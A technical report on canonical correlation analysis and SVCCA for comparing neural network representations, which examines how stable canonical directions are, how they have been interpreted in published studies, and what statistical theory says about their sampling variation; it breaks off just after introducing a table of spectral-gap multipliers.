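# Stability of canonical directions in CCA-based comparisons of neural networks, and bootstrap intervals as a test before interpreting them

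## What CCA and SVCCA compute

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds linear relationships between two sets of measurements taken on the same objects. *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Bykhovskaya and Gorin, 2025) traces the ideas behind it to Camille Jordan in 1875 and Harold Hotelling in 1936. Researchers now use CCA in genomics, ecology, econometrics and brain imaging. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) brought CCA to deep neural networks, to compare what two networks, or two layers of one network, have learned.

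Two networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights usually have no neuron-to-neuron correspondence, so comparing neuron 12 of one with neuron 12 of the other is not very useful. CCA compares weighted sums of neurons instead. It returns pairs of sums, one from each network, chosen so that the two sums in a pair are as correlated as possible across inputs. Researchers have sometimes interpreted these pairs as features that the networks share. That interpretation assumes that a new sample of inputs would produce roughly the same sums, which depends partly on exactly what the method returns.

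### From activation matrices to canonical pairs

When two networks process the same $N$ inputs, recording the output of every neuron in a layer of each network gives two activation matrices, $X$ with $N$ rows and $p$ columns and $Y$ with $N$ rows and $q$ columns. Each row corresponds to an input and each column to a neuron. Raghu and colleagues treat a neuron as a vector of its outputs over the whole dataset, and a layer as the subspace spanned by its neurons' vectors. (The more familiar vector, a layer's response to a single input, is a row.) We then subtract the mean from each column.

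Now choose one coefficient per neuron on each side, $b$ for $X$ and $g$ for $Y$. The products $Xb$ and $Yg$ each hold one number per input, and CCA picks the coefficients that make these two columns of numbers correlate most. Write $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_y$ for the covariance matrices within each side and $\Sigma_{xy}$ for the covariances between the sides. Kessler and Levina (2023), in *Computational Inference for Directions in Canonical Correlation Analysis*, define the $k$-th pair, in essence, as

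$$(\beta_k,\gamma_k)=\arg\max_{b,\,g}\; b^\top \Sigma_{xy}\, g \quad\text{subject to}\quad b^\top\Sigma_x b=g^\top\Sigma_y g=1,$$

with the further condition that $b^\top\Sigma_x\beta_l=g^\top\Sigma_y\gamma_l=0$ for every earlier pair $l<k$. The first condition gives both weighted sums unit variance. Some such rule is necessary, since doubling all the coefficients leaves the correlation unchanged. The second condition makes each new weighted sum uncorrelated with the earlier ones on its own side, and Bykhovskaya and Gorin prove that it is then uncorrelated with the earlier ones on the other side too. There are at most $\min(p,q)$ pairs, and their correlations come out in descending order.

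CCA can be seen as an extension of regression. Kessler and Levina point out that if $Y$ has a single column, the CCA coefficients are the least-squares regression coefficients up to a scaling factor. Like a regression coefficient, a canonical coefficient therefore gives a neuron's contribution with all the other neurons in the layer taken into account.

The whole sequence of maximisations has a solution in one step. Substitute $u=\Sigma_x^{1/2}b$ and $v=\Sigma_y^{1/2}g$, a change of coordinates known as whitening, after which every variable has variance one and no two variables on the same side correlate. The unit-variance conditions turn into the statement that $u$ and $v$ have length one, and the quantity to maximise becomes $u^\top M v$, where $M$ is the whitened cross-covariance. A singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors a matrix into two sets of orthogonal vectors and a list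 of non-negative strengths, then finishes the job:

$$M=\Sigma_x^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{xy}\,\Sigma_y^{-1/2}=USV^\top,\qquad \beta_k=\Sigma_x^{-1/2}u_k,\qquad \gamma_k=\Sigma_y^{-1/2}v_k.$$

The singular values on the diagonal of $S$ are the canonical correlations $\rho_1\ge\rho_2\ge\dots$. They are also the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces that the layers' neurons span, so a correlation of 1 means that a line lies in both subspaces.

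Because of whitening, CCA ignores how much variance a combination of neurons carries. *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares* (Helmer, Warrington and colleagues, 2024) describes CCA as effectively working on whitened data. A combination with little variance can therefore rank first if it correlates well with one in the other representation. Mixing a layer's neurons by any invertible linear map also does not change the canonical variates or their correlations. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) gives this invariance as the reason CCA suits neural networks, whose layers typically pass through such a map before later use.

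The inverses also have to exist. Zhuang, Yang and Cordes (2020), in *A technical review of canonical correlation analysis for neuroscience applications*, state the requirement as more observations than variables on each side. That is not sufficient if one neuron duplicates another, because the data then determine only the sum of their two coefficients. A smaller problem is that the most popular numerical routine, due to Björck and Golub, gives each weighted sum unit length instead of the unit variance used in the definition, so its coefficients shrink as $N$ grows. Kessler and Levina multiply them by $\sqrt{N-1}$ to correct this.

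### Direction, variate, correlation and loading

A CCA yields four kinds of quantity, and the literature mixes up their names.

| Quantity | Formula | What it holds | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical direction | $\beta_k$ | One coefficient per neuron | Weights, coefficients, canonical vector |
| Canonical variate | $X\beta_k$ | One value per input | Scores, canonical variable |
| Canonical correlation | $\rho_k$ | One number per pair | Between-set correlation |
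| Loading | $\mathrm{corr}(x_j, X\beta_k)$ | One correlation per neuron $x_j$ | Structure correlation |

Some papers use these terms differently. *Subspace Perspective on Canonical Correlation Analysis*, a 2016 paper on estimation error, uses "canonical loadings" for the coefficient vectors. More confusingly for this report, the "SVCCA directions" of Raghu and colleagues are combinations of neuron vectors with one entry per input, so they are variates in the table's terms. Someone who says that two networks share a direction may therefore mean that the networks order the inputs in a similar way, or may mean something about which neurons produce the ordering.

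A small example separates coefficients from loadings. Let one network have two neurons, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with variance one and with a correlation of 0.8 between them. One can then write $x_2=0.8\,x_1+0.6\,e$, where $e$ has variance one and does not correlate with $x_1$. Let the other network have two uncorrelated neurons of unit variance: $y_1$, which correlates at 0.9 with $x_1$ and not at all with $e$, and $y_2$, which correlates at 0.5 with $e$ and not at all with $x_1$. The covariances are

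$$\Sigma_x=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_y=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_{xy}=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0\\0.72&0.3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first pair matches $x_1$ with $y_1$, and the second matches $e$ with $y_2$. Since $e=(x_2-0.8\,x_1)/0.6$, its coefficients on neurons $x_1$ and $x_2$ are $-1.33$ and $1.67$. Multiplying each direction by $\Sigma_x$ gives the loadings.

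| | Pair 1 ($\rho=0.9$): coefficient | Pair 1: loading | Pair 2 ($\rho=0.5$): coefficient | Pair 2: loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.33 | 0.00 |
| $x_2$ | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.67 | 0.60 |

In the first pair, $x_2$ has a coefficient of exactly zero but a loading of 0.8. It correlates with the variate only because it correlates with $x_1$, and it adds nothing once $x_1$ is in the sum. In the second pair, $x_1$ has a large negative coefficient but no correlation with the variate, because its term cancels the part of $x_2$ that the two neurons share. None of this is due to sampling error, since the covariances are exact.

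Weights and loadings can also have opposite signs in measured data. *Understanding the Relationship between Cotton Fiber Properties and Non-Cellulosic Cell Wall Polysaccharides* reports both for its first canonical pair, where a cell-wall measurement labelled LM15 has a weight of −0.719 and a loading of 0.638. Someone using only the weights would report a negative contribution, even though the loading indicates a positive association.

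Users of CCA typically prefer loadings to coefficients, according to *Graph Canonical Coherence Analysis* (2026), because coefficients can be unstable when the variables on one side correlate strongly with each other. *Urban slum structure*, a study of land cover in Salvador, Brazil, notes that a variable with a small coefficient may be irrelevant, or other variables correlated with it may have taken its share of the weight. *A toolbox for decoding BCI commands based on event-related potentials*, from research on brain-computer interfaces, treats coefficients as filters and warns that a large coefficient need not mean that the channel's signal resembles the variate.

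Loadings can also mislead. In *A Tutorial on Canonical Correlation Methods*, Uurtio, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) simulated 60 observations of four independent variables and built the three variables on the other side from three of the four. The one left out, $a_2$, has no connection with the other side by construction. In the third pair its coefficient is only −0.10, but their printed covariance matrix implies a loading of about −0.40, because in that sample $a_2$ happened to correlate at 0.34 with the variable that dominates the pair. The coefficient is closer to the truth here. Coefficients are the weights used to compute a variate, while loadings measure how strongly each neuron correlates with it, so anyone making a claim about "the neurons behind a shared feature" needs to specify which of the two it rests on.

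### SVCCA and the projection-weighted score

SVCCA stands for singular vector canonical correlation analysis. It puts a reduction step in front of CCA and an average behind it.

1. Take the SVD of each centred activation matrix and keep the leading singular vectors, enough of them to account for 99 percent of the variance.
2. Run CCA on the two reduced matrices.
3. Average the canonical correlations into a single similarity score.

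SVCCA discards low-variance directions before applying CCA to address a weakness caused by whitening. The appendix to *SVCCA* describes a 50-dimensional layer A and two 200-dimensional layers, B and C, that each contain all 50 dimensions of A. The other 150 dimensions are noise in B and useful signal in C. CCA gives fifty correlations of 1 both for A with B and for A with C, even though A captures all the useful signal in B but only part of it in C. Discarding low-variance directions first distinguishes the two cases, provided that the noise is the low-variance part. This step also has a numerical motive. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) notes that CCA is sensitive to small perturbations when a matrix is ill-conditioned, meaning that some of its directions carry far more variance than others, and presents the truncation as a way to make CCA more robust.

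SVCCA runs CCA on $XQ$, where the columns of $Q$ are the retained singular vectors, written as coefficients over neurons. CCA returns a vector $a$ with one entry per retained singular vector, and the direction's coefficients over the original neurons are $Qa$. Both $Q$ and $a$ are computed from the data, and every SVCCA direction lies in the span of $Q$'s columns. SVCCA loses some of CCA's invariance, because rescaling individual neurons changes which directions carry the most variance.

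Published descriptions of SVCCA are inconsistent on two details, so scores from different implementations may not be comparable. The first is how many directions to keep. The main text of *SVCCA* sets the threshold at 99 percent of the variance, which is proportional to the squares of the singular values, but the formula in its appendix adds up the singular values themselves. For a layer with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 0.1, the squared rule keeps one direction and the unsquared rule keeps 99. The second is how to average the correlations. Raghu and colleagues divide their sum by the size of the smaller layer, while *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) divides by the number of dimensions kept after truncation. For two 512-neuron layers that each keep 100 dimensions and match perfectly on all of them, a literal reading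 of the first formula gives about 0.2 and the second gives 1.

Morcos and colleagues objected to the plain average on other grounds. It treats every variate as equally important to the layer, and they cite ample evidence that networks do not use a layer's full dimensionality. Their projection-weighted CCA replaces the average with a weighted one. Let $h_i$ be the $i$-th variate of the first layer, scaled to unit length, and let $z_j$ be the output vector of neuron $j$ in that layer. Then

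$$\tilde\alpha_i=\sum_j |\langle h_i, z_j\rangle|,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\tilde\alpha_i}{\sum_l\tilde\alpha_l},\qquad \text{score}=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i .$$

Each inner product is the loading of neuron $j$ on variate $i$ multiplied by the length of that neuron's output vector, so a variate gets a high weight if many strongly varying neurons correlate with it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) states that the score "counts agreement along high-variance directions more". The basic procedure has no SVD step, which *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) lists as the difference from SVCCA.

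In the two-neuron example, the absolute loadings on the $x$ side sum to 1.8 for the first pair and 0.6 for the second, which gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.5=0.80$. The plain average is 0.70, and so is the projection-weighted score computed from the $y$ side, where the two pairs have equal weights. The measure is not symmetric, as Morcos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, so one has to report which layer supplied the weights. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, gives its range as 0 to 1, with 1 for equivalent representations. That interpretation of 1 is slightly too strong for layers of unequal size, since the score also reaches 1 when the smaller layer's subspace lies inside the larger one's.

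Each of these scores reduces the comparison to one number, and most users stop there. But the main script in Google's *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the code for both papers, outputs the canonical directions as well as the correlations.

### What unlimited data would leave open

CCA does not always have a unique solution, even when the covariances are known exactly. The simplest ambiguity is in the sign: if $\beta_k$ and $\gamma_k$ solve the problem, so do $-\beta_k$ and $-\gamma_k$, because reversing both variates does not change their correlation. The sign a program returns depends on its algorithm. Uurtio and colleagues solved their example with two eigenvalue routines. For the second pair, one returned the coefficients −0.41, 0.09, −0.41 and −0.83, and the other returned 0.48, −0.11, 0.48 and 0.98. Apart from scale, these are the same direction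 with its sign reversed.

Winkler, Renaud and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Permutation Inference for Canonical Correlation Analysis* that CCA cannot establish the direction of an effect. This is true of a single coefficient, but relative signs stay the same because the two sides can only flip together. For example, if $x_1$ and $y_1$ both have positive coefficients in one solution, they both have negative coefficients in the other.

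Ties are a more serious matter. Suppose two pairs have the same canonical correlation $c$, with variates $u_1,v_1$ and $u_2,v_2$. Bykhovskaya and Gorin write out what happens if one mixes them in equal proportions on both sides. For any $\alpha$ between −1 and 1,

$$\left\langle \alpha u_1+\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,u_2,\;\; \alpha v_1+\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,v_2\right\rangle=\alpha^2c+(1-\alpha^2)c=c .$$

The mixture correlates as strongly as the originals and satisfies every condition in the definition. So the problem has a continuum of solutions, all rotations of one another, and CCA determines only the plane that the tied variates span.

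If both canonical correlations in the two-neuron example are changed to 0.7, the direction $(1, 0)$ is still a valid first answer, but so is the equal mixture of the two old directions, $(-0.24, 1.18)$. The neuron $x_2$ contributes nothing to the first solution and nearly everything to the second. The loading of $x_1$ also drops from 1 to 0.71, and that of $x_2$ rises from 0.8 to 0.99. The similarity score, the plain average of the correlations, is 0.7 for both solutions, so it doesn't show that the directions are arbitrary.

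In the extreme case, two layers span exactly the same subspace and every canonical correlation equals 1. This happens whenever one layer is an invertible linear transform of the other. Bykhovskaya and Gorin note that any orthonormal basis of the shared subspace can then serve as the canonical variates. The individual directions therefore carry no information, even though CCA measures the greatest possible agreement. Pairs with zero correlation are similarly interchangeable. Exact ties are rare in measured data, but with a finite number of inputs, two correlations that are close together cause much the same problem.

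### The bootstrap and the confidence interval

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary from sample to sample when only one sample is available. For CCA, we draw $N$ rows at random with replacement from the $N$ recorded inputs, so some inputs appear several times and about 37 percent do not appear at all. We take the same rows from $X$ and $Y$, which keeps each input's two sets of activations together, and rerun the whole analysis. A thousand repetitions give a thousand values of each coefficient, and their spread estimates how much the coefficient would vary across new sets of inputs from the same source. This assumes that the rows are independent draws from that source. A permutation test instead shuffles the rows of one matrix to break the pairing, and so tests whether any correlation exists. Bootstrap versions of a direction must also be matched to the original before they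 are compared, since each may be sign-flipped, reordered, or rotated.

A confidence interval turns that spread into a range. The simplest method sorts the thousand values of a coefficient and drops the lowest and highest 2.5 percent, leaving a 95 percent interval. The percentage means that if one repeated the whole study many times, with fresh inputs each time, about 95 percent of the resulting intervals should contain the true value. The share that actually do is the coverage, and it can be well below 95 percent if the procedure suits the problem badly. The true value is the coefficient that unlimited inputs from the same source would give, once a convention has fixed the sign. When two canonical correlations tie, the individual coefficients have no true value, so the coverage of their intervals is undefined.

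## How canonical directions have been read as features

A bootstrap interval for a coefficient is useful only for interpreting that coefficient, and much of the published work on networks does not interpret coefficients. Researchers have drawn three kinds of conclusion from canonical directions, and each needs a different kind of stability.

| Reading | Example of a claim | What can change without making it false |
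|---|---|---|
| Shared subspace | "These 25 dimensions hold what the two networks have in common" | Signs, order, and any rotation within the 25 dimensions |
| Values of one variate | "Both networks rank the images in the same way along this axis" | The coefficients, if the new ones give nearly the same values |
| Coefficients of one direction | "These twelve neurons make up the shared feature" | Only the overall sign and scale |

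### The 2017 projection experiments

The best-known evidence that canonical directions matter to a network comes from *SVCCA*. Raghu and her co-authors trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images, starting from different random weights. They applied SVCCA to matching layers, projected a layer's output onto the span of the top $k$ directions, and ran the rest of the network on the result without retraining. In a fully connected layer of 512 neurons, 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer.

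This result is striking because the later layers had learned to work with 512 numbers, and the projection removed 487 dimensions of variation. SVCCA also picks its directions only by their agreement with a second network, without using class labels or accuracy, yet the 25 that remained were almost enough for the task. In a smaller experiment with a network trained to fit four functions of a single input, projecting a 200-neuron layer onto 30 directions left the output looking very similar to the original. Raghu and colleagues also used the projections to compress networks, in one case cutting each compressed layer to 0.35 of its size with hardly any loss of performance.

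It is less clear how much of this is due to the second network. The baselines were subspaces made of individual neurons, either random ones or the most active ones, and both needed far more dimensions to reach the same accuracy. (For the 512-neuron layer, the published plot shows only the random neurons. The most active neurons appear for a pooling layer of 4,096 neurons and a later layer of 256.) But a weighted sum of all 512 neurons can carry more information than any single neuron, whatever method chose the weights. A closer comparison would be with the layer's own top 25 principal components, the combinations with the highest variance, especially as SVCCA begins by discarding low-variance directions. The plot doesn't include this comparison. It shows that combinations of neurons do better than single neurons, but not how much is gained by choosing the combinations for agreement between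 networks rather than for variance alone.

### What accuracy after projection can establish

Suppose the columns of $B_k$ are the first $k$ canonical directions, scaled to give variates of unit variance. Projecting every neuron's output vector onto the span of the $k$ variates replaces the activation matrix $X$ with

$$\hat X = X\,B_k B_k^\top\,\Sigma_x .$$

Now mix the $k$ directions by any rotation $R$. The new directions are the columns of $B_kR$, and

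$$(B_kR)(B_kR)^\top = B_k\,RR^\top B_k^\top = B_kB_k^\top .$$

The projected activations are the same, number for number. Every later layer therefore receives the same input, and the accuracy cannot change.

For example, one could replace the first two of the 25 directions with their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$. A neuron with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 on the original pair has coefficients of 0.71 and 0 on the new pair. Someone listing "the neurons in the second feature" would include this neuron when using the original pair and omit it when using the new one. Accuracy after projection is the same for both pairs, so it can't be used to decide which list is right. CCA selects the original pair because its correlations are ordered and maximal, a criterion unrelated to how well the network classifies images.

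Accuracy supports the claim that the subspace is sufficient for the task, but it does not show that no other subspace would be. A choice between ten classes depends on nine differences between outputs, so in a layer that feeds directly into a linear ten-class output, any projection that preserves those differences also preserves accuracy. Many 25-dimensional subspaces meet this condition, so a new sample of images could produce a noticeably different subspace with the same accuracy.

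### Directions that persist through training

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues studied which parts of a layer settle early in training and whether they stay settled. They used convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and recurrent language models trained on the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 text collections. When they compared a layer during training with the same layer at the end, many canonical correlations were still changing well after the network's performance had levelled off.

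Morcos and colleagues ran CCA between a layer early in training and the same layer halfway through. They took the 100 most correlated vectors and the 100 least correlated, and measured how similar each group was to the layer at other points in training. The top 100 stayed similar throughout, while the bottom 100 soon became dissimilar. They interpreted the top group as signal and the bottom group as probable noise, because the network had evidently reached its final performance without the bottom group converging. This motivated their projection-weighted score.

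The comparison is partly circular, because selecting the groups by their correlation at the halfway point guarantees a gap there. The later checkpoints are more informative because the selection did not use them. The gap persisted at those checkpoints, so early convergence did predict later stability.

In this experiment, however, "stable" means stable as training changes the network's weights. A bootstrap instead keeps the weights fixed and resamples the inputs. A direction might persist throughout training when computed from one set of images and still differ when computed from another. The experiment also tracks each group of 100 vectors as a whole, so the vectors could rotate within their group without affecting the result. The paper's appendix describes one method of statistical inference, Bartlett's test, which estimates how many canonical correlations differ from chance. Morcos and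 colleagues left it for future work because it requires a lot of computation, and it tests the correlations rather than the directions.

In another experiment, they trained five networks on correctly labelled images and five on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. In later layers, the networks trained on correct labels were more similar to each other than the memorising networks were. So the similarity CCA finds reflects what the networks learned as well as their shared architecture. At the output layer, the networks within each group were highly similar on training images, but only those trained on correct labels were also similar on test images.

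The paper ends by asking what is special about the directions that different networks preserve. It cites the 2017 projections as evidence that these directions are "sufficient for the network computation", and says the properties that explain this remain unknown.

### Selecting dimensions in image encoders

Recent work has moved from measuring similarity to using the directions as a tool. In *Representation Selection via Cross-Model Agreement using Canonical Correlation Analysis*, Lewis, Gregor and Santos-Villalobos (2026) run CCA on the outputs of two pretrained image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. They keep as many dimensions as the smaller encoder has, then train a linear classifier on the projected outputs of each encoder. Their main experiments use vision transformers in four sizes, with 192, 384, 768 and 1,024 output dimensions, and a tenth of the training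 images in ImageNet-1k, which has a thousand classes.

The table gives classification accuracy in percent. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which the same encoder had a partner of equal size, so CCA kept all of the encoder's dimensions.

| Encoder | Partner | Dimensions kept | Unprojected | PCA | CCA | CCA, all dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (384) | Tiny | 192 | 63.3 | 61.9 | 65.9 | 68.4 |
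| Base (768) | Tiny | 192 | 68.6 | 65.8 | 69.9 | 74.7 |
| Base (768) | Small | 384 | 68.6 | 68.4 | 73.1 | 74.7 |
| Large (1,024) | Tiny | 192 | 79.6 | 78.1 | 76.3 | 81.2 |
| Large (1,024) | Small | 384 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| Large (1,024) | Base | 768 | 79.6 | 79.8 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

On average, CCA outperformed the unprojected outputs by 1.0 percentage point and principal component analysis (PCA) by 2.0, although it did worse than both in two of the six pairings. Lewis and colleagues conclude that agreement between models identifies semantically useful subspaces, and does so better than variance within one model. The 2017 plot has no comparison with PCA, and at first sight this one favours agreement.

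The last column makes this interpretation doubtful. When CCA keeps all of an encoder's dimensions, it selects nothing. By the paper's definitions, it centres, whitens and rotates the data, and these steps are reversible if the covariance matrix has an inverse. Accuracy still rose substantially. The Tiny encoder went from 34.2 percent to 44.7, 44.8 and 44.8 with the Small, Base and Large encoders as partners, and to 45.0 with a partner of its own size that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. The partner affects only the rotation, and a linear classifier trained by gradient descent should do about equally well on rotated data. Whitening is therefore the more likely cause of the gain, probably because it makes the classifier easier to train.

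Lewis and colleagues interpret these gains as structure passing from larger or fine-tuned models to other models, but the nearly identical results across partners suggest that the gains don't come from the partner. A baseline that whitens the data without a partner would show whether one is needed, but the paper compares CCA only with PCA and with no projection.

Discarding dimensions always lowers accuracy relative to the last column, though sometimes only slightly. The Base encoder loses 1.6 points when it keeps half its dimensions and 4.8 when it keeps a quarter. So the shared subspace contains most of what the classifier needs, which is again a claim about the subspace as a whole.

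Lewis and colleagues compute the projections on training images and measure accuracy on validation images. They repeat each experiment with five random seeds, which vary the data split and the classifier's starting weights, and report a standard deviation in accuracy of at most 0.01 percent. Accuracy could be this steady even if the individual directions differed greatly between runs. Comparing the directions from the five runs would have checked their stability with little extra work, but they report only accuracies.

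The results of CCA can depend heavily on which inputs are used and in what proportions. On Caltech-101, the accuracy of a Base encoder trained on image–caption pairs fell from 86.3 percent to 55.2 after CCA, while PCA raised it to 91.6. Lewis and colleagues attribute the drop to unequal class sizes, which let the most common classes dominate the covariance estimates. Accuracy fell steadily as they made the class sizes in the training set more unequal. Small sample size does not seem to fully explain the drop, since accuracy rose slightly on Oxford-IIIT Pets, another small dataset.

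### Variates as axes shared between models

The opening illustration in *SVCCA* compares variates from two networks on a small regression task. Raghu and colleagues first plotted the outputs of the most active neurons in the two networks across the dataset, and the curves looked quite different. They then plotted the top SVCCA pairs, and the two curves in each pair were almost identical up to a sign. The second plot shows that the networks respond similarly to the inputs along these axes, but it doesn't show which neurons are responsible.

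*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to 23 language models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. It covers two unwanted behaviours, sycophancy (going along with whatever the user believes) and getting stuck in repetition.

1. In each model, a classifier with a sparsity penalty picks out internal units whose activity predicts sycophantic text. It selects between 42 and 101 units per model.
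2. PCA reduces these units to the components that account for 90 percent of their variance.
3. CCA compares each pair of models on the same 6,678 responses.

The last two steps amount to SVCCA with a lower variance threshold, applied to preselected neurons. Two further steps treat the resulting axes as meaningful objects. Wang and colleagues choose the sign of each variate so that sycophantic responses have the higher average. They also weight each axis by its canonical correlation, which they call its reliability, when they measure how well the axes separate the two kinds of response. With a single axis, the measure is

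$$G=\rho_1^2\,\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2}{\sigma_w^2},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average values for sycophantic and other responses and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance within each group (the paper adds a small constant to the denominator). The weighting assumes that a highly correlated axis is a dependable one, although a high correlation does not guarantee a stable direction.

They argue that the models arrange the responses similarly along a small core of shared axes, and that the remaining axes are specific to a model or family. They do not claim that the models share neurons or have identical subspaces. They ran the analysis on two versions of the data, one using the units' activations and the other using the size of each unit's contribution to its layer's output. As a baseline, they repeated the procedure with an equal number of randomly chosen units.

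| | Activations, selected units | Activations, random units | Contributions, selected units | Contributions, random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First canonical correlation | 0.938 | 0.667 | 0.974 | 0.817 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.515 | 0.222 | 0.648 | 0.233 |

The random baselines for the first correlation come from the appendix. The table in the main text gives lower values, 0.367 and 0.317, which would make the selected units look much more distinctive. The appendix figures are probably the right ones, because the appendix discusses them at some length and concludes that a single high correlation is not decisive evidence. It treats the mean correlation as stronger evidence, and the selected units have a clear advantage on that measure.

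Random units seem to correlate so strongly because all the models react to the same obvious properties of the text, such as its topic or length. If so, the shared axis is real but may have little to do with sycophancy. The appendix offers another explanation, that CCA can find a favourable combination in any two high-dimensional sets of features. With this many responses, that is probably not the main reason, because the largest sample correlation would be about 0.24 for independent, normally distributed data with 6,678 rows and 101 variables on each side.

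In every model, the classifier selected units that predict the same labels on the same responses, so combinations of these units that track the labels will correlate across models almost by construction. Comparing against random units does not control for this. Shuffling the labels before selecting the units would be a better control. The appendix lists this as a planned check, but the summary table of alignment results covers only random units.

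Wang and colleagues fit CCA once for each pair of models and compute the correlations on the same responses they used for fitting. The main text describes some related linear predictions between models as held-out, but the appendix says they were fitted and scored on the common sample. With so many responses, in-sample scoring should not inflate the correlations much. The larger problem is that a single fit cannot show whether the second or third axis would reappear with other responses.

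The paper also reports interventions, which are stronger evidence than correlations. In all 23 models, strengthening the component of the model's activity in its repetition subspace produced a higher repetition rate than weakening it did, with an average difference of 0.119. But these subspaces come from PCA within each model, and the steering does not use CCA, so the result does not extend to individual canonical directions.

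### Coefficients as explanations

Claims about coefficients are rarer in this literature, but Raghu and colleagues made a cautious one in 2017. They projected the 512-neuron layer onto its top directions, then projected the same layer onto the neurons that mattered most to those directions. Projecting onto 100 neurons gave lower accuracy than projecting onto the first 20 directions, so they concluded that each direction involves at least five neurons on average. This follows if the 100 neurons were the best possible choice. The claim is about how widely the coefficients are spread across neurons and does not depend on the value of any single coefficient.

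Sparse CCA goes further. It forces most coefficients to be exactly zero, so that the variables left over can serve as an explanation. Wu, Rousseau and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Canonical Correlation Analysis with Sparsity*, develop a fast version of the method and include an interpretability task among their applications, in which coefficients on words explain document embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent texts. Their method first estimates a single matrix $C$ that links every variable on one side to every variable on the other:

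$$\min_C\;\tfrac12\left\|\tfrac1N XCY^\top-I\right\|_F^2+\eta\sum_{i,j}|C_{ij}| .$$

The second term penalises non-zero entries, with its strength set by $\eta$. Taking an SVD of the estimated matrix and rescaling the result gives the canonical directions. A word whose row in $C$ is entirely zero does not contribute to any of them.

Unlike the other applications, this one has a theorem about which variables are selected. Wu and colleagues prove that if the sample is large enough and relevant variables correlate only weakly with irrelevant ones, then with high probability the method selects no irrelevant variables. If the relevant variables also have strong enough effects, the method selects all of them and nothing else. This theorem is the strongest available argument for interpreting coefficients, because it gives the conditions under which the interpretation is correct.

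Those conditions are hard to meet with text. The theorem assumes independent observations from a multivariate normal distribution, and word counts are far from normal, though Wu and colleagues report similar results in simulations with heavier-tailed data. Words also tend to occur together, and they warn that when several variables correlate strongly, the method tends to keep one and drop the others, even if all are relevant. If "court" and "judge" usually appear in the same documents, an explanation may list only one of them, so the absence of the other is weak evidence that it is irrelevant. Wu and colleagues suggest adding a penalty that encourages the method to select correlated variables together, or a penalty on predefined groups.

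Rotation also limits the theorem, whose error bound for the directions applies only after the best possible rotation. The bound therefore covers the subspace and not each direction separately. The simulations likewise measure error as a distance between subspaces, and they set all the true canonical correlations equal, at 0.9, 0.7 or 0.5, which leaves the individual directions undefined. A row of zeros stays zero under any rotation, so the theory can support the claim that a word matters to at least one of these directions, but not the claim that it belongs to the second direction.

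Wu and colleagues use cross-validation, which tests a fit on data left out of it, to choose the penalty, and they propose a permutation test for choosing the number of directions. Neither resampling procedure measures how much a word's coefficient would vary in a new sample of documents. They call sparse CCA a "hypothesis-generating tool", which seems a fair description of what a list of words from a single fit can offer.

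## Theory: why estimated directions move when the data change

None of the network studies above reported how far a canonical direction moves when the inputs change. Statistical theory can predict this for sufficiently well-behaved data, and large movement has two main causes in the theory. The direction's canonical correlation may be close to another one, which leaves a small spectral gap, or there may be too few inputs for the number of neurons. More inputs help in either case, but how many more are needed depends on the cause.

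### A small spectral gap

In the simpler setting, the number of neurons stays fixed while the number of inputs $N$ grows. The estimated directions then approach the true ones, and the remaining question is how quickly. Anderson's *Asymptotic Theory for Canonical Correlation Analysis* (1999) derives the large-sample distribution of the estimated coefficients. According to Kessler and Levina, Anderson reviewed several decades of earlier results and found faults in all of them. The version of his result that they use requires jointly normal data, the same number of variables on both sides ($p=q$), and canonical correlations that are positive and all different.

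Write $B_{ij}$ for the true coefficient of neuron $i$ in direction $j$. For large $N$ the estimate is approximately normal around this value, with variance $\sigma^2_{ij}/N$, where

$$\sigma^2_{ij}=\tfrac12 B_{ij}^2+\sum_{k\neq j} m_{jk}\,B_{ik}^2,\qquad m_{jk}=\frac{(1-\rho_j^2)\,(\rho_j^2+\rho_k^2-2\rho_j^2\rho_k^2)}{(\rho_j^2-\rho_k^2)^2}.$$

The term $\tfrac12B_{ij}^2$ comes from scaling. The unit-variance condition applies to the sample variance, which differs slightly from the true variance. This difference changes all the coefficients of a direction by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which neurons have the largest coefficients.

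The sum matters more. It contains the neuron's squared coefficients in all the *other* directions, each with a multiplier $m_{jk}$. They appear because the estimated direction is roughly the true one plus small random amounts of the others:

$$\hat\beta_j\approx\beta_j+\sum_{k\ne j}\varepsilon_k\beta_k,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon_k)=\frac{m_{jk}}{N}.$$

In any finite sample, variate $k$ on one side has some accidental correlation with variate $j$ on the other. CCA can fit this accidental correlation by tilting direction $j$ towards direction $k$. If $\rho_k$ is much smaller than $\rho_j$, even a slight tilt loses more correlation than it gains, so the leak $\varepsilon_k$ stays small. If the two are nearly equal, tilting loses almost no correlation, and the estimated direction depends largely on the accidental correlation.

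For several pairs of correlations, the table gives the multiplier and the number of inputs at which the leak has a standard deviation of 0.05.

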